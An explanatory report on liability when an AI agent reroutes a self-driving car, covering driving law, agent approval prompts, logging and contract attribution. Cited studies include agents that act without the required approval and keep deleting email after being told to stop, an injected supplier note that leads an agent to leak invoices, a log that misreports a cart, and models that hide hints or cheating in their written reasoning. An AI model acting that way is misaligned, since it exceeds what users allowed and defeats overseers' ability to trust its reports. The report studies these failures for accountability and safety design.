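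That last duty could change the result for Maya. If the navigation screen plainly showed that the new route left the roads where her car could drive itself, a German court might expect her to act before the car prompted her to take over. A British user-in-charge has no general duty to monitor the car. The German duty adds some protection when the driver is attentive, but it also makes her legal position depend on what she should have noticed while the law allowed her to look away.

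In 2021, Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within approved areas. The rules require a technical supervisor, a human who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre from outside the vehicle. Britain's nearest equivalent is the no-user-in-charge operator, which can be a company.

### Whether any of these rules reaches the agent

Several of these rules apply to parts of what Maya's agent did, though they mostly impose duties on the carmaker or on Maya. None was written for an agent made by a company other than the carmaker that reroutes a car and fills its screen with questions.

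The duty to drive safely during the transition period does not depend on who chose the route, so a carmaker that is the authorised self-driving entity can't excuse an unsafe handover by saying that someone else's software set the destination. This is the strongest protection in the British scheme, because the carmaker published the API and can decide how the car responds to a new destination.

The user is responsible for unpaid tolls and road charges on a bad route, because section 48 removes immunity when a car enters a road without payment of a required charge. If the agent's new route had crossed London's congestion charging zone, Maya could have been liable for the unpaid charge even though she never chose to go there. She would also lose her immunity if she, or somebody else with her knowledge, had deliberately interfered with the car's equipment and this caused the feature to be on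 outside its authorised locations. Sending a valid destination through the carmaker's own API is unlikely to count as interference.

The rules on screens have a larger gap. The Department for Transport expects a user-in-charge to be able to use the car's built-in screen, because that screen will switch off when the car issues a transition demand. Using a mobile phone remains illegal. If Maya was answering her agent on the built-in screen, the car should have ended the conversation. If she was holding her phone, she was probably committing an offence, but the car had no control over the phone's screen, and the agent could also have kept talking through the phone's speaker.

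The October proposals to the UN would leave the same gap, because they would make the car suspend only activities that it provides or enables and that it allows because it is driving itself. They exempt navigation and music, which drivers may use at any time. An agent's question about which entrance to use could look like navigation. Draft UN guidance also counts the instrument display among the places where an attentive driver may look. If a carmaker let an agent show its questions there, the car's camera might register Maya as ready to drive while she was reading about a tyre shop.

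In British criminal law, three older offences come closest to covering the agent provider. The Act extends the first two to software and adds a more serious version of the third.

| Offence | What the Act adds | Would it apply to Maya's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a vehicle | The vehicle's mechanism now includes its self-driving software and the information stored with it. | Probably not, because Maya and the carmaker both allowed the command. It might apply to a stranger who hijacked the agent to redirect her car. |
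| Fitting unsuitable parts | Parts now include software, and fitting includes "otherwise making software interact with" a vehicle. | Possibly, if connecting the agent made the car dangerous to use. It is uncertain whether a general-purpose assistant is a vehicle part. |
| Causing danger to road users | A more serious offence applies if the conduct makes an automated vehicle break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone. | Probably not, because the underlying offence requires a person to act intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause. |

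The offence of fitting unsuitable parts has the most potential because its wording covers connection as well as installation, but it was designed for garages and parts sellers. A prosecutor would have to show that the connection itself made the car unsafe, even though on most days it would at most change a destination.

The Act does provide for one kind of outside command. Under section 57, a police officer who could order a human driver to stop can send the same direction to an automated car. If the car can't obey directly, it may issue a transition demand at once and pass the substance of the direction to the user-in-charge before the transition period ends. She then knows both that she has to drive and what the command was. No comparable rule required Maya's car to tell her that her agent had changed the route, or that this was why she had to take over.

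Ministers could add such a rule without a new Act, because they can attach requirements to any vehicle's authorisation. They could make the route check described earlier compulsory, and require a car to refuse a change that leaves too little time for a handover and to tell the user who sent it. The Department for Transport already lists a car's ability to recognise the limits of where it can drive itself as a possible requirement. Silencing an agent on Maya's phone would be harder, because authorisation binds the entity behind the car but doesn't give that entity control over her agent provider. The carmaker could at least allow an agent to use its API only if the agent goes silent when the car signals a transition demand.

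## Asking the user to approve an agent's action

Maya was already answering a prompt from her agent when her car demanded that she take over driving. An approval prompt is much like the car's request, known as a transition demand, because both occur when software has reached the limit of what it may do alone and needs a person. But regulators tell carmakers how to make transition demands, while agent providers mostly design their approval prompts as they like.

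### Four ways of asking

The most cautious agents ask before every action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask by default before writing each file and running each command. As a result, users couldn't start a long task and walk away.

Other agents ask only before certain kinds of action. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can continue after the user closes her laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser asks by default before visiting a new website. It asks separately before doing anything that is hard to reverse or commits the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Under that rule, Maya's agent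 would have asked her about the £60 fee. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking every time to allowing everything. One setting lets ChatGPT approve actions it rates as low-risk.

In a third design, a second AI model decides which actions may go ahead. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The classifier never approves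 some actions, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside address.

Finally, an agent can do all the work and ask for approval at the end. Engineers at Adobe let Claude Code build and check web pages, then review the finished changes themselves. This suits work that stays in draft until someone accepts it. It would not have suited Maya's errand, because the car had already changed course by the end. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

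The name of a setting can be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. An instruction in the conversation is weaker still. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. An approval prompt is dependable only if software outside the model blocks the action until the user answers.

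### What users do with the prompts

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

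Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users interrupted for mixed reasons. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption is a sign that somebody was watching, but that person might still miss a dangerous step.

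Users who do get prompts rarely refuse them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no. A plan is probably easier to judge because it describes what the agent is trying to do, while a permission prompt may show a single line of code.

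Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

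### Whether people catch an agent's errors

Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, and the other 110 got past both.

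The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, especially on prompt injection.

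A command can also look harmless yet complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

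The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
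| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from showing people more information. With that information, they also took about twice as long to decide. A prompt that gave Maya only the name of the new entrance would have looked harmless. A better one would have added that her car couldn't drive itself all the way there. But she had about 22 seconds before the turning, and the typical volunteer needed 33 seconds to judge a prompt like that.

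People may approve actions that go beyond an agent's assigned tasks even when software flags them. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven, but this group blocked only 53.9% of them.

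A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked about 40%. They set most of their rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Some participants may have wanted the extras, since a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance she hadn't requested. The experiment measured whether participants kept the agent to its task, which is slightly different from whether they got what they wanted.

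Checking finished work is hard too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a mistake the basic checks didn't detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did.

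*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a computer-use agent. One participant ordered a pizza with side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

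### Agent prompts and driving handovers compared

The handover rules for automated cars are written for people who may be slow or distracted. The table compares these rules with two of the agents described above.

| What a handover needs | Automated driving | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noticeable warning | The car gives visible and audible warnings and makes them stronger. | **Partly.** It asks in the chat, which the user may have left. | **Partly.** It asks about some blocked actions, but most actions run without a prompt. |
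| Enough time | UN Regulation 157 normally gives at least 10 seconds. | **Mostly.** It pauses for an answer, but a shop's offer may expire. | **Mostly.** A manual prompt waits, but events elsewhere may not. |
| Safe operation while waiting | The car continues to drive. | **Partly.** It pauses, but other systems carry on. | **Partly.** It holds back the command, but earlier changes remain. |
| A safe state if nobody answers | The car slows down and stops. | **Sometimes.** This depends on whether the half-finished task is harmless. | **Sometimes.** The same applies. |
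| A clear moment when responsibility moves | In Britain, the user's immunity generally ends with the transition period. | **No.** | **No.** |

Neither agent meets all five requirements. Both do best on the time requirement, because a program, unlike a moving car, can wait overnight for an answer. They do worst on responsibility, because clicking "approve" may have legal effects, but the prompt doesn't establish who is accountable for the result.

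The two designs also don't account for other demands on the user's attention. Even if Maya's agent had asked a clear question and waited for her answer, it could still have distracted her from the car.

### What a safe stop means for software

A car that nobody takes over comes to a standstill. Software has three rough equivalents.

If the user doesn't answer a request for approval, the simplest option is for the agent to pause. If ChatGPT stops before confirming a booking and Maya doesn't answer, she has no booking but owes nothing. Pausing is safe only if the steps already taken are harmless by themselves, which can depend on their order. An agent that switches Maya's car insurance should buy the new policy before it cancels the old one. If it has to wait for her after buying the new policy, she pays for two policies for a while but stays insured.

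An agent can also hold a payment. Hotels and petrol stations routinely reserve an amount on a customer's card and collect it later. The tyre shop could have reserved Maya's £60 and collected it only after she agreed to the fee. If she never answered, the reservation would lapse. The shop and its payment company would have to cooperate, so an agent provider can't arrange this alone.

The third option is to undo the action. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code, and some email services delay each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Undoing an action becomes harder once other people have acted on the result. An agent may be able to cancel a flight for a full refund but not recover the hotel deposit. Before an agent starts a task with several steps, its provider therefore needs to know whether the agent can reverse all of them.

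In some tasks, an agent can't safely stop to ask for approval. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to watch for intruders on its network, and at 3 a.m. the agent detects someone copying patient records. Disconnecting the server would stop the theft, but doctors on the night shift would lose access to prescriptions. If the agent waits for permission, the copying continues, and nobody can undo it afterwards. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which servers the agent may disconnect and how doctors will work without them.

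### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel indicated only whether the valve had received a command to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Many accounts of the accident nevertheless emphasised operator error. The participant who trusted the agent's log of the pizza order made much the same mistake.

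A person in this position may still have done something wrong. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators criticised her, as well as Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was careless, but people are bad at watching a system that seldom needs their intervention, and Uber had given her that job.

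Approval prompts can put users in the same position. Each click leaves a record that the user agreed, which a provider can produce after an accident. More prompts mean more evidence of consent, even as users pay less attention to each one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual lists of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". To judge how much blame Maya deserves for approving the new entrance, we would need to know whether the prompt mentioned the road, whether she had time to read it, and whether she could have refused without losing her appointment.

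### Asking less often, about bigger decisions

Approval is still useful, especially for actions that are rare, irreversible and harmful if wrong. When Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Claude labelled only 0.8% irreversible. If that is roughly right, an agent could ask before every irreversible action and still interrupt its user far less than the old Claude Code did. But programming dominated the sample, and the share would probably be higher for an agent that mostly sends messages and makes purchases.

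People also seem to pay more attention when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

Users have information that a classifier lacks. A second model may detect a command that would wipe a database, but only Maya can decide whether keeping her 9:00 appointment is worth £60. That is a good reason to ask her about fees and priorities and to leave technical checks, such as whether her car can drive the new route, mainly to software.

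The discussion paper from IMDA's working group in Singapore supports matching human involvement to risk. It links an agent's range of tools to how much harm it can do, and less human intervention to a greater risk of unexpected behaviour. It also distinguishes between users approving steps along the way and approving only the result. A calendar assistant might need approval only for the result, while an agent that can reroute a car needs approval for some of the steps. The group says newer interfaces, which may run in the background or be built into other products, could affect how well users can understand and override an agent. It expects this to influence how much oversight the law can reasonably demand of users.

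In its separate governance framework for agents, published in January 2026, IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. These checkpoints are hard to define because they have to cover circumstances, such as whether a car is moving, as well as types of action.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

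- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, except that two people must generally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. A provider that relied only on approval prompts would have trouble calling its oversight effective if users approved dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did. The safe-state requirement would also oblige the provider to work out what happens when a task stops halfway.

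High-risk systems fall into two main groups. For listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Maya lives in Britain, but Article 14 probably wouldn't cover her agent in the EU either, because booking tyres is not a listed use. It could apply if an employer used the same agent to sort job applications. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. But the European Commission must take Article 14's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

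## What the records can prove

A record of Maya pressing "approve" would prove only that she pressed it. To divide responsibility for the cyclist's injury, an investigator would also need to know what the screen showed Maya, what the agent sent next and how the car responded. Different companies hold these records, and some may not have kept them.

| Record | What it could settle in Maya's case | Who probably holds it |
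|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Whether Maya set any limit on the fee or the route | The agent provider |
| The permissions | Whether her approval covered rerouting a moving car | The login service and the carmaker |
| The model and software versions | Whether a later test uses the same software that ran that morning | The model developer, agent provider and carmaker |
| What the agent saw | Whether any message or page mentioned where the car could drive itself | The agent provider |
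| Each action | Which destination the agent sent | The agent provider and the carmaker |
| Each reply from the target system | Whether the car accepted the destination without a warning | The carmaker and the agent provider |
| Each warning to the user | When the car's demand and the agent's questions reached her | The carmaker for the demand, the agent provider for the questions |
| A shared clock | Which of these events came first | Nobody |

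These records matter more for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent may not repeat a fault when it is run again with the same input. A successful rerun therefore doesn't prove that the agent behaved well the first time.

### The recorder in an automated vehicle

UN Regulation 157 requires every car with an automated lane keeping system to have a data storage system for automated driving. This system is separate from the event data recorder in many ordinary cars, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

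The version of Regulation 157 in force since January 2023, published by UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these vehicle rules, makes the recorder store a list of events and not a continuous film of the journey. The events include:

- switching the system on or off, and whether the driver did so by steering, braking or accelerating;
- each transition demand, with its reason;
- the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre;
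- a detected collision or a severe failure.

Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version that was running. In Maya's case, the entries would show whether the car was driving itself, when it prompted her to take over and how she eventually did. They would be less useful for explaining why it prompted her, because the possible reasons include a "planned event" and an "unplanned event" but not a change of destination. A handover that an agent caused could look the same as one caused by unexpected roadworks.

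Regulation 185, the broader set of rules due to take effect in January 2027, goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data: time-stamped events, such as the car leaving the conditions it can handle, and a detailed series of measurements of the car's movements and what its sensors detected around a trigger such as a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a correction in April 2026 made images mandatory too, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the matching Global Technical Regulation uses the same interval. The final changes to Regulation 185 before the June vote also affected data recording, but GlobalAutoRegs mentions no new interval, so the adopted text very probably keeps the seven seconds.

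In the earlier example of a safe stop, Maya's car issued its demand at 0 seconds, began slowing at 10 and was hit at 12. If the collision triggered the recorder, the images would run from 5 seconds to 19. They would cover the braking and the impact but miss the start of the handover, so investigators would have to rely on the time-stamped events for that part. The car's recorder would not show what was on Maya's phone.

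### How long the car keeps its data, and who may read it

Regulation 157 doesn't set a retention period. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, and the manufacturer must document the recorder's capacity. A footnote mentions a possible standard of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use.

Six months may be too short, because an injured person in England generally has three years to start a claim. In January 2022, the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended that the company responsible for a self-driving car keep the car's data for 39 months, according to MLex's *UK report on automated cars spotlights major data-protection questions ahead*. That would leave three months after a last-minute claim. German law requires the recorded data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

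Under Regulation 157, anyone with the right equipment must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, even if the main power has failed. The recorder must also resist tampering. But national law, not the regulation, determines who is entitled to the data. In Germany, if a third party needs the data for a claim after an accident, the vehicle's keeper must have it passed to them, which would help the cyclist.

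Maya might be able to read some of the record on the car's display. Under draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the display should show when someone switched the automated feature on or off, but data-protection rules may restrict access to the times. Without the times, she could not use the display to prove that the transition period was still running.

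### What agents log

No regulation sets a comparable recording standard for AI agents, so which records survive depends on the product. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's own computer and by default deletes it after 30 days. Microsoft's audit log for its 365 Copilot assistant records who used it, when, and which files it drew on, but the text of the conversation is stored separately. Microsoft's standard retention period for audit records is 180 days. An employer with administrators and a legal department can extend these periods or export the logs, but Maya probably wouldn't know there was a log to save.

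Anthropic found out about the false tip to the Philadelphia police after 72 days. If it had deleted its test records after 30 days, it might never have known about the tip.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. These duties, like those in Article 14, apply to the listed uses only from December 2027.

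Article 12 is much less specific than the vehicle rules. It sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. An agent that recorded every command but no screenshots might comply and still leave investigators unable to determine what it was responding to. The retention duty covers only logs under the company's control, so it may not apply to a transcript on a customer's laptop. Article 12, like Article 14, probably doesn't cover Maya's agent.

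### Where the trail breaks

Suppose everyone in Maya's case kept a complete log. The agent provider would file the morning's events under a session number, the shop under a task identifier and the carmaker under Maya's account. The shop's log might show that its agent proposed a new entrance, and the carmaker's log might show that an authorised app sent a destination, with nothing to connect the two events. Only the agent provider's log would contain both, and the cyclist may be suing that provider.

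The A2A documentation offers a partial solution. It recommends that agents attach a common trace number to their messages. Each company can then copy the number into its own log. But this works only if every company does so, and the carmaker's API isn't part of the A2A exchange. The signed tokens and mandates described earlier can prove who authorised a request, but not what happened after the car accepted it.

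The clocks may also be too inaccurate to show which event came first. Suppose the car's recorder times the transition demand at 8:41:08, and Maya's phone times the agent's question at 8:41:09. Regulation 157 allows the recorder to be wrong by up to one second. If the phone can be wrong by as much, the demand came between 8:41:07 and 8:41:09 and the question between 8:41:08 and 8:41:10, so either could have come first. If the demand came first, the agent interrupted a handover already under way, but if the question came first, Maya was already busy when the car made its demand, which a carmaker ought to plan for.

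The crash recorder can't be used to match the car's records to the agent's log, because by design it doesn't record the time of day. UN Regulation 160, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the date and time, the vehicle's identification number, its location and any information about the driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R169* (2026) describes a proposal with the same exclusions for heavy vehicles. Investigators can still line up the car's two recorders, because Regulation 157 lets them measure backwards from the moment the crash recorder was triggered. If national law requires anonymity, the combined download gives only these intervals. It would show that the demand came 12 seconds before the impact, but not where that moment fell in the agent's log.

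### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is often incomplete, so an investigator who reads it may not learn the full reason the agent sent the new destination.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a hint made a model change its answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Some hints presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a computer system, and the models often did not mention those hints either.

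These models are now old, and the test used hints that a model could follow without working anything out. Later in 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried hints that were too complicated to use without writing out intermediate steps. The models nearly always revealed that they were using these hints. Reasoning is therefore more dependable evidence when the model needed it to do the task. Copying a new entrance from one message to another takes no intermediate steps, so the agent's reasoning could easily omit the real reason for choosing that entrance.

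Training can make a model's written reasoning less dependable. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model monitoring another model for cheating on programming tasks caught far more of it when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. An investigator would need to know whether the developer had trained the model this way.

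An explanation the agent gives after the accident is even weaker evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When they traced the model's internal calculation, they found that it had used a different method. An agent asked to explain its conduct a week later would be relying on the log, as anyone else would.

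Even incomplete reasoning can show what an agent had considered before it acted. Suppose that just before sending the destination, Maya's agent wrote, "The new entrance may be outside the automated driving area, but the appointment is at 9:00." This shows that the agent had connected the entrance with the car's limits, though not that punctuality was the reason for its decision. The provider could therefore hardly argue that its product had no way of detecting the problem. An investigator should check the sentence against the information the agent had actually received, because models sometimes invent facts. If the reasoning doesn't mention the limit, the agent may still have read it.

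The cyclist may also struggle to get the full text of the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have often given customers only a summary, which could leave out the sentence that matters. The cyclist might need a court order to get the original.

### Tracing fault through a graph

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way for courts to turn such records into findings about people and companies. They don't want to make AI a legal person. Their method treats an agent's behaviour as evidence of the human choices behind it, under three headings:

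- **Goal-directedness** stands in for intent. A court would examine what the developer built the system to pursue.
- **Predictive processing** stands in for foresight. A court would examine the risks that the system could predict or had logged.
- **Safety architecture** stands in for the standard of care. A court would compare the safeguards with reasonable alternatives.

The court then draws a graph whose nodes are humans, organisations and AI agents. Arrows show who influenced whom, and each is labelled with what passed along it and weighted by its legal importance. In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. The developer's arrow gets a high weight if the developer rewarded speed over legality and ignored logged warnings. The user's arrow gets a low weight if her request was innocent,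 but a high one if she told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

In Maya's case, suppose investigators find that the agent provider's tests showed the agent rerouting moving cars and questioning people during handovers, and that the provider released it without a fix. The carmaker's API accepted any valid destination without checking the route. The shop changed its entrance because of roadworks and knew nothing about the car.

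| Arrow | What passed along it | Weight | Evidence that could change the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer → Maya's agent | General training | Light | Tests showing that the model often ignored safety limits |
| Agent provider → Maya's agent | A design that didn't check whether the car was moving | Heavy | Proof that a fix was not feasible |
| Maya → her agent | "Get me to the tyre shop by 9:00" | Light | An instruction to ignore the car's warnings |
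| Tyre shop → its agent | Permission to change the entrance | Light | A message stating that the car had to drive itself there |
| Carmaker → driving system | Acceptance of a new route without a prior check | Moderate | Earlier reports of failed handovers after a route change |
| Maya → driving system | A late response | Light | Proof that she noticed the demand and chose to finish her message |

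The remaining arrows start from software. The shop's agent sends the entrance to Maya's agent, which sends the destination to the driving system. The driving system and Maya's agent then send demands to Maya, and the last arrow runs from the driving system to the cyclist. Mukherjee and Chang treat an arrow between two AI agents as a conduit that carries responsibility from the people who shaped the first agent. On these facts, a court would look first at the agent provider and then at the carmaker.

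That result depends on the facts assumed above and on a judgment about each weight. Mukherjee and Chang leave the weighing to the court and offer no formula for turning "heavy" and "moderate" into shares of the damages. Two experts could agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about who should pay most. The graph also can't establish whether Maya would have responded in time if the agent had been silent, or whether the carmaker owed the cyclist a duty to check the route.

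Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer can't claim ignorance of risks described in its training data, though they accept that courts would have to work out the limits. This test for foresight could cover almost every developer, because a model trained on much of the internet has probably processed some description of nearly every kind of accident. Logged warnings are better evidence because they relate to the particular action, but relying on them penalises the companies that keep them. A provider that recorded every warning would give a claimant's lawyers strong evidence, while one that recorded nothing might give them less. Mukherjee and Chang would count documented compliance with safety standards in a company's favour, which would only partly offset that disadvantage. A legal duty to keep the logs would address it more directly.

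### The privacy cost of full logging

A complete record of what Maya's agent saw would include the tyre booking, but also much else, such as her card details and her friends' messages. OpenAI could keep screenshots from Operator, a computer-use agent it released in 2025, for up to 90 days after the user deleted them. A car's cameras also record passers-by. *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy*, from the British transport research company TRL, gives outward-facing video as an example of personal data that a company may need for safety but collect without explicit consent. It proposes that companies keep a register, open to the regulator, that lists each type of data they collect, whether it may identify anyone and how long they keep it.

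The provider could follow the German approach to vehicle data, keeping an agent's records for a short time on ordinary days and for longer after an accident. But a car can detect a collision, whereas an agent that has cancelled a stranger's booking may have no sign that anything went wrong. The provider could keep commands, replies and warnings for years and delete most screenshots within weeks. It could also store a digital fingerprint of each deleted screenshot, which couldn't restore the picture but would let Maya prove that nobody had altered her copy, if she had saved one.

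## When the user is bound by what the agent did

Suppose complete, consistent logs show that Maya's agent clicked a button accepting a £60 cancellation fee. Maya never reached the tyre shop, and the shop charged the fee to the card stored in her account. Even with these logs, whether she owes the money depends on when an agent's act counts as its user's.

### Contracts that software makes

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in every state except New York. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers E-SIGN's definition of an "electronic agent" broad enough to cover modern AI agents. But E-SIGN supports such a contract only if the program's action is "legally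 attributable to the person to be bound", and courts have to decide when it is.

Under section 10 of UETA, a person who mistakenly orders 40 tyres instead of four from a shop's program can escape the contract if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must tell the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the tyres, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this protection through its terms. But the protection covers errors an individual makes while dealing with somebody else's program. If her own agent orders 40 tyres, she may have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the shop knew or had reason to know about the error.

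The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, two parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

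English courts reach similar results without such a statute, because they generally judge agreement by how each side's conduct would look to a reasonable person. In 1971, the Court of Appeal treated a car park's ticket machine as making an offer on behalf of the company that ran it. Under this approach, a shop that receives a completed booking from Maya's account can usually treat it as hers.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

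Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on a much more expensive surprise in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to quote prices. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin at which the program would offer to sell each unit of the currency ether if it could not find enough market data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

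One night in April 2017, an oversight at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its supply of outside prices. Quoine's software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and bought ether for them at the only prices on offer. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. No human took part in the trades. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

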